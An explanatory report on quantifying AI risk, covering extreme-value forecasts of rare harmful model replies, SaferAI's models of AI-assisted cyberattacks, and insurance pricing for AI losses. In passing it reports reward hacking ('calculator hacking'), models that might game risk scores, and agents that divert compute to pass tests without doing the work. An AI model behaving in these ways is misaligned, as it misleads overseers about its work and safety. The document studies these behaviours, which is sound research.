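AI developers also need to extrapolate beyond their records. A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) adapted extreme value theory to this problem. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

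Their method relies on the fact that a model's replies are partly random. A prompt that gets a refusal on one try may get a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth. Each prompt therefore has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. This can be measured, or at least approximated, even if no harmful reply has appeared. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

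ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The line is the exponential case of the generalized Pareto distribution, with ξ = 0. Extending it gives the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back gives a probability.

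Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful reply to the worst prompt | |
|---|---|---|
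| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. In most tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes one calculation and doesn't require sampling thousands of replies. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

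The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A lognormal-type model fitted to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250. The errors shrank with more data, from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 20 with 1,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is good for an extrapolation this long, but an expected loss calculated from such a forecast could still be ten times too high or too low.

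The method was also less prone to underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. Its figure was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the rival model.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when each prompt gets one reply, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even if no prompt is dangerous on its own. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the overall chance is 63%. The average error here was a factor of about 20 with 1,000 test prompts.

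In a smaller test of whole replies instead of single sentences, the method's predictions of when some prompt would succeed on more than half of tries were correct 75% of the time. But the test and deployment prompts always came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and Jones and colleagues didn't study such shifts.

### Later tests of the forecasts

The method has since done worse on real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, which the paper chose because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

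Schwarzer and Niekum traced the error to three sources. Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' errors were mostly in that direction. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, and makes it too low when the tail is heavier than exponential. The forecast can also be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. Ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred of these, but a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of including none, in which case a line fitted to the test scores can't reveal them.

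The prompts in the 2025 study all came from one automated procedure, so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts, and missing one kind of prompt mattered less. The 34% figure therefore shouldn't reassure a developer whose users are more varied.

Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models to make the forecast accurate, which cut its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the toxic prompts, where they changed the model as little as possible, the error fell by a factor of 3.2. They warned that a model trained this way might get lower risk scores without becoming safer.

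*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful replies from fewer samples. Testing each request only once can miss these replies. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74% when asked each one 10,000 times. The researchers used importance sampling, in which they altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to give a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and could measure a probability of about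 one in 10,000 with 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to accurately predict the worst case among new prompts. This was much easier than the earlier task, because they predicted from 30% of a set of paraphrased requests to the other 70%. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both.

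Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability of rare behaviour in stages, using only a model's replies. Their method might find the most extreme tenth of replies, generate new prompts similar to the ones that caused them, find the most extreme tenth of the new replies, and so on. If three such stages are followed by one in which 20% of replies are extreme enough to count as the event, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They measured how often models produce extremely long or repetitive text, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts are sequences of tokens generated from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

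OpenAI has instead tested forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release of GPT-5.4, they compared the forecasts with the rates observed in use. Most forecasts across three releases were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate for the behaviours that had changed most.

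This method doesn't extrapolate, so it can't measure very rare behaviour. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 100,000 simulated replies rules out only rates above about three in 100,000, which still allows up to 30,000 cases in a billion replies. The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, so a larger sample would not have corrected it.

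## SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Estimating losses from AI misuse takes more than a forecast of how often an AI model gives harmful help, because much of that help causes no damage and the rest causes very unequal amounts. SaferAI has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate these losses in dollars per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each risk model compares attackers who get no real benefit from AI with attackers who have unrestricted access to it.

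### The formula and a worked example

All nine risk models use the same formula:

expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Murray and colleagues applied it in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors, and the probability of success into the steps of the attack.
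3. Estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI (the baseline).
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if the attackers' AI had a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

SaferAI published the full working for one baseline, in which criminal groups of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt data, and demand a ransom.

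| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Probability of success | | 6.4% | |
| Ransom per successful attack, counting victims who refuse to pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

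The 6.4% chance of success comes from multiplying the probabilities of nine steps, such as getting in and spreading through the network. The most likely values for these probabilities range from 50% to 90%. Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step, so they can be multiplied, as in a reactor's event tree. Because they are multiplied, small improvements compound. If AI raised the probability of each of the five hardest steps by a tenth (from 50% to 55%, for example), the chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 10.3%.

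Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year. Murray and colleagues offered this only as a rough figure and used simulation for their main results. The expected loss is well above this product of most likely values. If one treats each factor's percentiles as its minimum and maximum, the PERT rule gives means whose product is about $162 million.

The figure of 200 attempts a year is based on little hard data. Murray and colleagues estimated that a group of ten has time to attempt about 150 attacks a year. Records of successful attacks suggest three or four per person per year, which implies 350 attempts per group if one in ten succeeds. A group that wants one paid ransom a month would need about 400 attempts a year. Murray and colleagues chose 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

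The other two estimates assume a success rate of 10%, while the rest of the risk model uses 6.4%. Using 6.4% would raise the 350 attempts to about 550. For a given number of recorded successes, a lower success rate implies more attempts, so errors in the two factors would partly cancel. A simulation that draws them independently therefore overstates the uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues also checked the baseline against known ransom payments. The ten groups would collect about $21 million a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this business earned as much per person, ransoms would total about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in this scenario. The rest is recovery costs, and that estimate is probably too high because it comes from a survey that asked firms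 about their most significant attack.

### From benchmark scores to risk factors

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that earned rewards for the people who reported them. The team used one of the two benchmarks for each factor, such as BountyBench for the number of groups and Cybench for recovery costs.

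They then ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For Cybench they used the time the fastest human team needed, and for BountyBench they combined four rankings by a language model. An expert estimated what each factor's value would be if the attackers' AI could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. The resulting table converts a benchmark score into a probability, a number of groups or a sum of money, so analysts can look up the values for a new AI system without consulting the experts again.

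The method assumes that each AI system has a single place on the difficulty scale, but real systems don't. In the best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues could find, a system had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

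Some of the links between tasks and factors are also weak. Cybench serves as a proxy for ransom size because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well criminals can encrypt a victim's files. Murray and colleagues conceded that ransom size may be unrelated to either benchmark.

### Nine experts and a language model

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated only the ransomware scenario, which has ten uncertain factors. Each expert had to estimate every factor at five difficulty levels, making 50 sets of estimates, and then revise them after an online discussion. Each set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. Without the stated confidence, anyone using the estimates would have to guess whether "highest" meant a maximum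 or a 95th percentile.

In the discussion, experts disagreed on points that a benchmark can't settle. Some expected AI to bring in new criminal groups. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier, because the gangs that supply ransomware want deposits from newcomers, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if the group making it has a reputation.

The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average was 0.38 across experts, but only 0.08 for one of them. Another expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

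The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, too many for human experts to make. For eight of them, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if its figures for groups, attempts and damage were each half the experts' figures, its total would be an eighth of theirs. In the full simulation, the increase in total risk calculated from the experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the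 increase calculated from the language model's.

The shapes of the distributions differed too. The human estimates became more skewed as the assumed AI became more capable, and their mean was above the 75th percentile. A lognormal distribution has this property only if σ is above about 1.35, so the skew is close to that of the repair costs in the first section. The language model's estimates were narrower and showed no such trend. The model sometimes estimated a lower risk for more capable AI, although its instructions specified that this AI could also solve all the easier tasks.

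Nobody knows whether the humans or the language model came closer to the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), whose second author also worked on the SaferAI study, tested panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers. A panel estimated one AI agent's hidden score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other agents' scores. With the two strongest language models, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. For Cybench and a third benchmark, CyberGym, the correlation turned negative when the panels weren't told the names of the agents and the benchmark, so they had been using knowledge about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

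This is good evidence that language models can estimate benchmark scores, which lie between 0% and 100% and have close comparisons, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate how many criminals will take up ransomware. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the SaferAI elicitation, the panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities and disagreed most on open-ended ones such as counts. Lorenz and Fritz traced one systematic gap to an ambiguous question, and rewording the question closed it. Some of the difference between human and language model estimates may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

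The panels' ranges are a more serious problem for estimating tails, because they contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If language models are also too confident about damage, a simulation based on their ranges will underestimate the probability of very large losses.

### Why AI seemed to reduce some risks

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk from phishing by amateurs rose the most, because AI can already research targets and write personalised emails. With AI that solves every benchmark task, the estimates were higher still. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

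Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. According to the language model's explanations, current AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Estimated risk is the product of four factors, so small reductions compound. If each factor falls by 5%, the total falls by 19%.

The second cause was an error in the method. The language model often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline, even when it was given the baseline range. This lowers the mean if the baseline has a long right tail. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million, with a minimum of $0.2 million and a maximum of $10 million. The PERT mean is $2.4 million. The language model estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.6 million to $2.4 million. The mean is now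 $1.3 million, so the expected damage falls by 45% even though the most likely damage rises by 20%.

Murray and colleagues found the same effect in individual factors of three other scenarios, so it must have hidden part of the increase there too. One remedy would be to ask estimators only how much AI multiplies each factor, then multiply the whole baseline distribution by that amount. A 20% increase would then raise the mean by 20%, whatever the estimator thought about the range.

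### Uncertainty about an average

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. For the ransomware scenario, 100,000 draws from the language model's estimates gave the following annual totals. The last column shows the mean of a lognormal distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles; this figure is not from the study.

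| Attackers' AI | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile | Mean if lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion | about $450 million |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion | about $780 million |

The $103 million in the first row isn't comparable to the baseline's $102 million, because the first figure is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of most likely values. Murray and colleagues compared the means and found an increase.

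The $1.7 billion figure means that, according to the estimates, there is a 5% chance that average annual damage is at least that high. It is easy to misread as meaning that damage will exceed $1.7 billion in one year out of 20. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the spread in these ranges is the analyst's uncertainty about a frequency and a cost. The simulation doesn't model how losses vary from one year to the next.

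An insurer or a government would need to account for both uncertainty about the long-run average and variation between years. The baseline is about 128 successful attacks a year, and if they were independent, the number would usually vary by only about 9%. But if many groups exploited the same flaw in a popular program, one year could be far worse than the rest, even if everyone knew the long-run average exactly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to support statements such as "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". To make such a statement about a particular year, they would have to add the variation between years.

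Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time preserves the covariance between them, because an expert who expects more criminal groups than the others may also expect more damage per attack. But it gives the most pessimistic expert great influence over the mean. If eight of the nine experts estimated the same total and the ninth estimated 100 times as much, the ninth would account for 93% of the mean. A budget based on that mean would depend almost entirely on whether the ninth expert was right. Leaving that expert out would be no safer, because the high estimate might be correct.

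### Damage with an upper limit

Murray and colleagues used PERT distributions, which have a maximum, for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage. They argued that this rules out impossible values. But they wrote that damage per attack is likely to be heavy-tailed, and that modelling the tail separately would probably improve the estimates.

Suppose the 95th percentile of damage from an attack is $10 million, and damage above that follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1. The mean of the largest 5% of losses is then 11 times $10 million, or $110 million, so they contribute 5% × $110 million = $5.5 million to the overall mean. If damage were instead capped at $15 million, the largest 5% could contribute at most $0.75 million. The mean damage an expert has in mind could therefore be several times higher in the first case than in the second, even if the expert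 gave the same most likely value and 95th percentile in both.

As with banks, it is reasonable to cap losses that fall only on a firm's owners. If no loss could exceed $1 billion, the contribution of the largest 5% of losses in the example would drop from $5.5 million to $2.3 million. But one of SaferAI's scenarios is an attack on a large electricity company that cuts off about a million customers, and most of the damage would fall on people other than the company's owners.

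In principle, the experts' estimates already include the tail, because the damage factor is an average over all successful attacks. An expert who knew that one attack in 1,000 causes an enormous loss could raise the average accordingly. Murray and colleagues doubt that people can do this by intuition. Even if they could, the average would be very uncertain. In the example above, the largest losses contribute $3 million if the exponent is 1.2 and $10.5 million if it is 1.05, and no expert is likely to know which exponent is right.

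Another approach is to ask experts about catastrophes directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts to estimate the chance of at least one worm attack in 2026 that causes $10 billion or more in damage. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. When the experts assumed that AI capable of producing such worms was widely available, their median estimate roughly tripled, and median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, but the study provides a point on an exceedance curve, the probability of damage above $10 billion, and SaferAI's results don't.

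### Narrow questions or one direct question

Commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that experts would give better estimates if researchers simply described an AI system and asked for the annual damage. Multiplying separate factors leaves out how people respond. If attacks become very profitable, criminals will make more of them, so attempts and damage will rise together, a positive covariance that the formula omits. If losses mount, firms will spend more on defence, which would lower the probability that an attack succeeds.

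The SaferAI researchers accepted much of this. They said that the biggest drawback of their risk models for now was probably that the models are static, and that assuming independent factors was a limitation. Statistical tools can link the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates could do more harm than good.

SaferAI's researchers defended asking narrow questions because experts had told them these were easier to answer, and because a textbook on elicitation cites three older studies in which breaking a question down improved the answers. But they weren't sure whether this improvement remains when the answers are multiplied together. Narrow questions also show where the risk comes from, so a defender knows which step to block.

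The reader replied that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree with the formula, and the organisers' choice of formula hides that disagreement. The researchers answered that experts asked for a total may be imagining different attacks, so their disagreement might not be about the risk. They plan to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct estimates of the total to correct the factor-by-factor ones. That seems the best way to settle the argument, because a large gap between the two totals would show that the formula had left something out.

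The risk models also leave out new defences, some of which will use AI, and assume that attackers can always get around an AI developer's safeguards. Both choices make the estimates too high. The models also leave out kinds of attack that nobody has made before, which makes the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact figures for decisions. The nine scenarios also don't add up to total cyber risk.

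### Newer AI and recorded attacks

The estimates for "current" AI are already out of date. They assume AI that solves 55% of Cybench tasks, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. Murray and colleagues noted that the BountyBench figure was probably too low because nobody had published results for the newest systems. Since then, Anthropic has restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) judged that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend.

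SaferAI's figures for AI that solves every benchmark task are therefore probably a better guide to the present than its figures for late 2025. But they are the same for any two systems that solve every task, even if one is far more dangerous. The reader on LessWrong similarly said that benchmark scores are little help in predicting the impact of Mythos Preview. SaferAI doesn't appear to have published updated estimates, though its researchers are working on adding other indicators, including tests on realistic simulated networks and records of real incidents.

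Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified their users' activity by the same 14 attack stages that SaferAI uses. Together, the users had used AI in all 14. This supports SaferAI's decision to look for effects throughout an attack, but Anthropic chose accounts for which it had detailed evidence, so they may not be typical. Counts of banned accounts also don't show how many attacks succeeded, what they cost, or whether they would have failed without AI.

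In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues proposed checking a risk model's predictions against actual losses. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, something in the model is wrong. Smaller errors will be much harder to detect. If AI doubled the ransoms in the worked scenario, it would add about $21 million a year, under 3% of the worldwide total for 2024. That total had fallen by 36% in a single year, so a doubling in one scenario would not be noticeable in the overall figures.

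## Insuring AI without a record of losses

Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, but the records for AI are short and go out of date quickly. They therefore have to price AI coverage before there are enough losses to check their forecasts against. If the price is too low they lose money, and if it is too high they lose customers.

### How an insurer sets a price

An insurance premium has three parts:

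premium = expected loss + costs + r × capital

Costs include salaries, commissions and claims handling. Capital is money the insurer keeps so it can pay claims in a very bad year. Investors supply this money and could lose it, so they demand an extra return, r.

Insurers often estimate the expected loss and the capital with a compound Poisson model, which banks also used for operational risk. Events arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each brings a loss of random size. The year's total is

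X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of events and each Z is the size of one loss. If the sizes are independent of each other and of N, the mean of X is λE[Z] and its variance is λE[Z²]. The variance depends on squared losses, so a few huge ones can account for nearly all of it.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms against mistakes by their AI agents. Each firm makes an average of 0.05 claims a year, and claim sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $400,000. Each policy has an expected annual loss of $20,000 and a standard deviation of $126,000, more than six times the expected loss. Together, the 1,000 policies have an expected loss of $20 million and a standard deviation of only $4 million, because the firms' good and bad years largely cancel.

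To survive all but the worst year in 200, the insurer must be able to pay about $31 million. That takes $11 million of capital, or $11,000 per policy, on top of the expected loss. With costs of $6,000 per policy and an r of 10%, the premium is about $27,000.

### Shared faults and single enormous losses

Pooling works in this example because the claims are independent and none is very large. Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update causes a claim at every firm. Each firm also averages 0.04 claims a year from causes of its own. The expected loss per policy is still $20,000, and a single firm's claims record would look the same as before. But a year with a faulty update costs the insurer about $416 million.

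Pooling also works badly if the claims are independent but heavy-tailed. The last row of the table uses a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1 and the same mean claim of $400,000.

| 1,000 policies | Expected loss per policy | Total in the worst year in 200 | Capital per policy | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent claims, light tail | $20,000 | $31 million | $11,000 | $27,000 |
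| One fault can hit every firm | $20,000 | $416 million | $396,000 | $66,000 |
| Independent claims, heavy tail | $20,000 | about $170 million | about $150,000 | about $41,000 |

If claims were independent and light-tailed, selling ten times as many policies would cut the capital needed per policy by about two-thirds. With the heavy tail, the cut would be only about a fifth. With the shared fault, there would be almost no cut, because the new customers would all make claims in the same year as the old ones.

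Insurers can protect themselves from a heavy tail by limiting what each policy pays. With a limit of $5 million per claim, the worst year in 200 costs about $20 million instead of $170 million. But the limit lowers the insurer's expected loss from $20,000 to $8,900 per policy, and the other $11,100 falls on the insured firms and the people they harm. In this example, a government or firm that used premiums to estimate the expected harm from AI would miss more than half of it.

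### The record of AI incidents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* contains the most direct evidence on how AI losses are changing. Its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, although total incidents quadrupled. An insurer that sets premiums by a customer's revenue or staff numbers could miss that increase, so the paper recommends tracking how much each customer uses AI.

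The indices combine public incident databases, lawsuits, companies' disclosures and several measures of use. According to the paper, these data are too noisy and the period is too short for strong conclusions. The indices also count incidents rather than dollars, so they provide no information about the tail of the loss distribution.

The evidence that losses are becoming more severe consists of examples. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies.

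These cases suggest that larger losses have become possible, but the largest loss on record also tends to rise with the number of incidents, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. With a tail exponent of 1.5, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss 2.5 times as big. Nobody appears to have published dollar amounts for enough AI losses to estimate a tail exponent.

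The evidence that AI losses could be correlated is better, since three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments. If they had equal shares of that 80%, a fault at one of them could affect about 270 of the 1,000 firms in the example and cost $107 million, over three times the loss in the worst year in 200 if claims were independent. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, unrelated to AI, caused correlated losses because many firms relied on the same supplier. The paper puts the damage in the US at tens of billions of dollars.

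Market share measures only how far a fault could spread. Firms that use the same supplier may run different versions of its models, with different safeguards and for different tasks, so a fault might leave many of them unharmed. Estimating the correlation between their losses would require data on how often one fault has harmed several customers at once.

The paper's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also carried out the analysis of incidents. The company has a commercial interest in persuading businesses that AI needs special insurance and insurers that they can sell it profitably. That interest doesn't justify dismissing the figures, and the paper is open about their weaknesses, but someone else should repeat the analysis.

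### Thresholds and common losses

The case for heavy tails is mostly theoretical. One argument is that damage may stay small until some threshold is crossed and then jump. Suppose each failure of an AI agent causes R further failures on average, for example because other agents act on its false output. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total. That is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is above 1, a single failure can spread until there are no more systems to reach. If R is exactly 1, the threshold, the total number of failures has a Pareto-like tail with an exponent of 0.5, and therefore an infinite mean if the supply of systems is unlimited.

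A small change in how closely agents are connected could therefore turn a light tail into a very heavy one, and the incident record might show little sign of it beforehand. But this result comes from a mathematical model that assumes a chain reaction. Nobody has measured R for real AI agents, and it could be close to zero for most of them.

Misuse could have a threshold too. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Few people both want to make a biological weapon and know how. An AI model as capable as a human expert could give the necessary skills to people who want to make one but don't know how. The risk would then rise sharply when models reached that level, even though earlier models had caused no losses of this kind.

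Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, takes a different approach and models an economy in which one disaster hits every firm. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, though the paper gives his own views. Firms in the model hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks that nobody authorised, such as passing a test without doing the work. The more capacity the agents divert across the whole economy, the higher the probability q of a common loss, which leaves only a fraction ρ of output. People therefore expect to keep a share

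m = 1 − q + ρq

of what the economy produces. Each agent values its firm's expected profit, which shrinks as m falls, and a score for the unauthorised task, which doesn't. A higher chance of disaster makes honest work less rewarding to the agent compared with cheating, so it diverts more, which raises the chance again. Wages and prices push the other way. When agents divert capacity, useful AI services become scarce, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of honest work earns more profit.

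For some parameter values, the model has one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot. An insurer that had seen only the first could badly underestimate the chance of a loss common to many firms. One firm's premium would also depend on what every other firm's agents were doing, which no audit of the insured firm alone could reveal.

The feedback is weak when the expected common loss is small. If a disaster would destroy a fifth of output, raising its probability from 1% to 10% lowers m only from 99.8% to 98%. Pinter asked several AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion and almost no feedback. These answers are AI models' opinions about how AI behaves, so they are weak evidence that the risk is low. Pinter also assumes, without measuring it, that diversion makes a common loss more likely.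 Because the common loss always destroys the same share of output, the model describes correlation between losses and doesn't support any particular tail exponent.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for its initial public offering, with 90 pages on risks (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

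Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that its insurance policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" that AI incidents could cause, and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover it (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money.

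Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. These move part of the tail risk from that party to Anthropic.

Anthropic could pay for a large loss itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds at $131 billion, but it also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A $50 billion loss would use up over a third of the funds, probably when customers were leaving and new investors were hard to find.

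The warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they have good reason to mention remote ones. But they also want to sell shares, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. The statement about insurance is more informative, because a company that buys cover knows what insurers have offered it.

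### Exclusions and new cover

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, reports that the head of cyber insurance at Liberty called Anthropic's warning "a signal". Insurers had already begun to react. Most of their exposure to AI comes from "silent" cover, older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the silent share of exposure to AI agents at over 90% in March 2026. Insurers with such policies have taken on the risk without charging for it and may not know how much of it they hold.

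Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from these policies. A few now sell insurance that explicitly covers AI, though the terms vary widely. The paper argues that such cover could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. It recommends excluding losses that start with a failure at the AI model's supplier.

In the example of 1,000 firms, excluding the faulty update from coverage would lower the premium from $66,000 to about $23,000, but it would leave each firm uninsured against the 1% chance of such an update. The exclusion also works only if investigators can tell whether the supplier or the customer caused a loss, which requires detailed logs.

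Waiting for a longer claims record may not help much. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so claims from two years ago involve systems whose longest tasks were about a sixty-fourth as long as today's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes testing each customer's AI system and using the results in place of past claims. The tests might show which of two similar systems makes more mistakes, but converting a test score into an estimate of losses in dollars involves the same difficulties as SaferAI's models of cyberattacks.

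### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

Tests and claims can't put a price on a disaster that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for finding such disasters and estimating their cost:

1. A team writes a detailed story of one AI disaster, including who does what, where and when.
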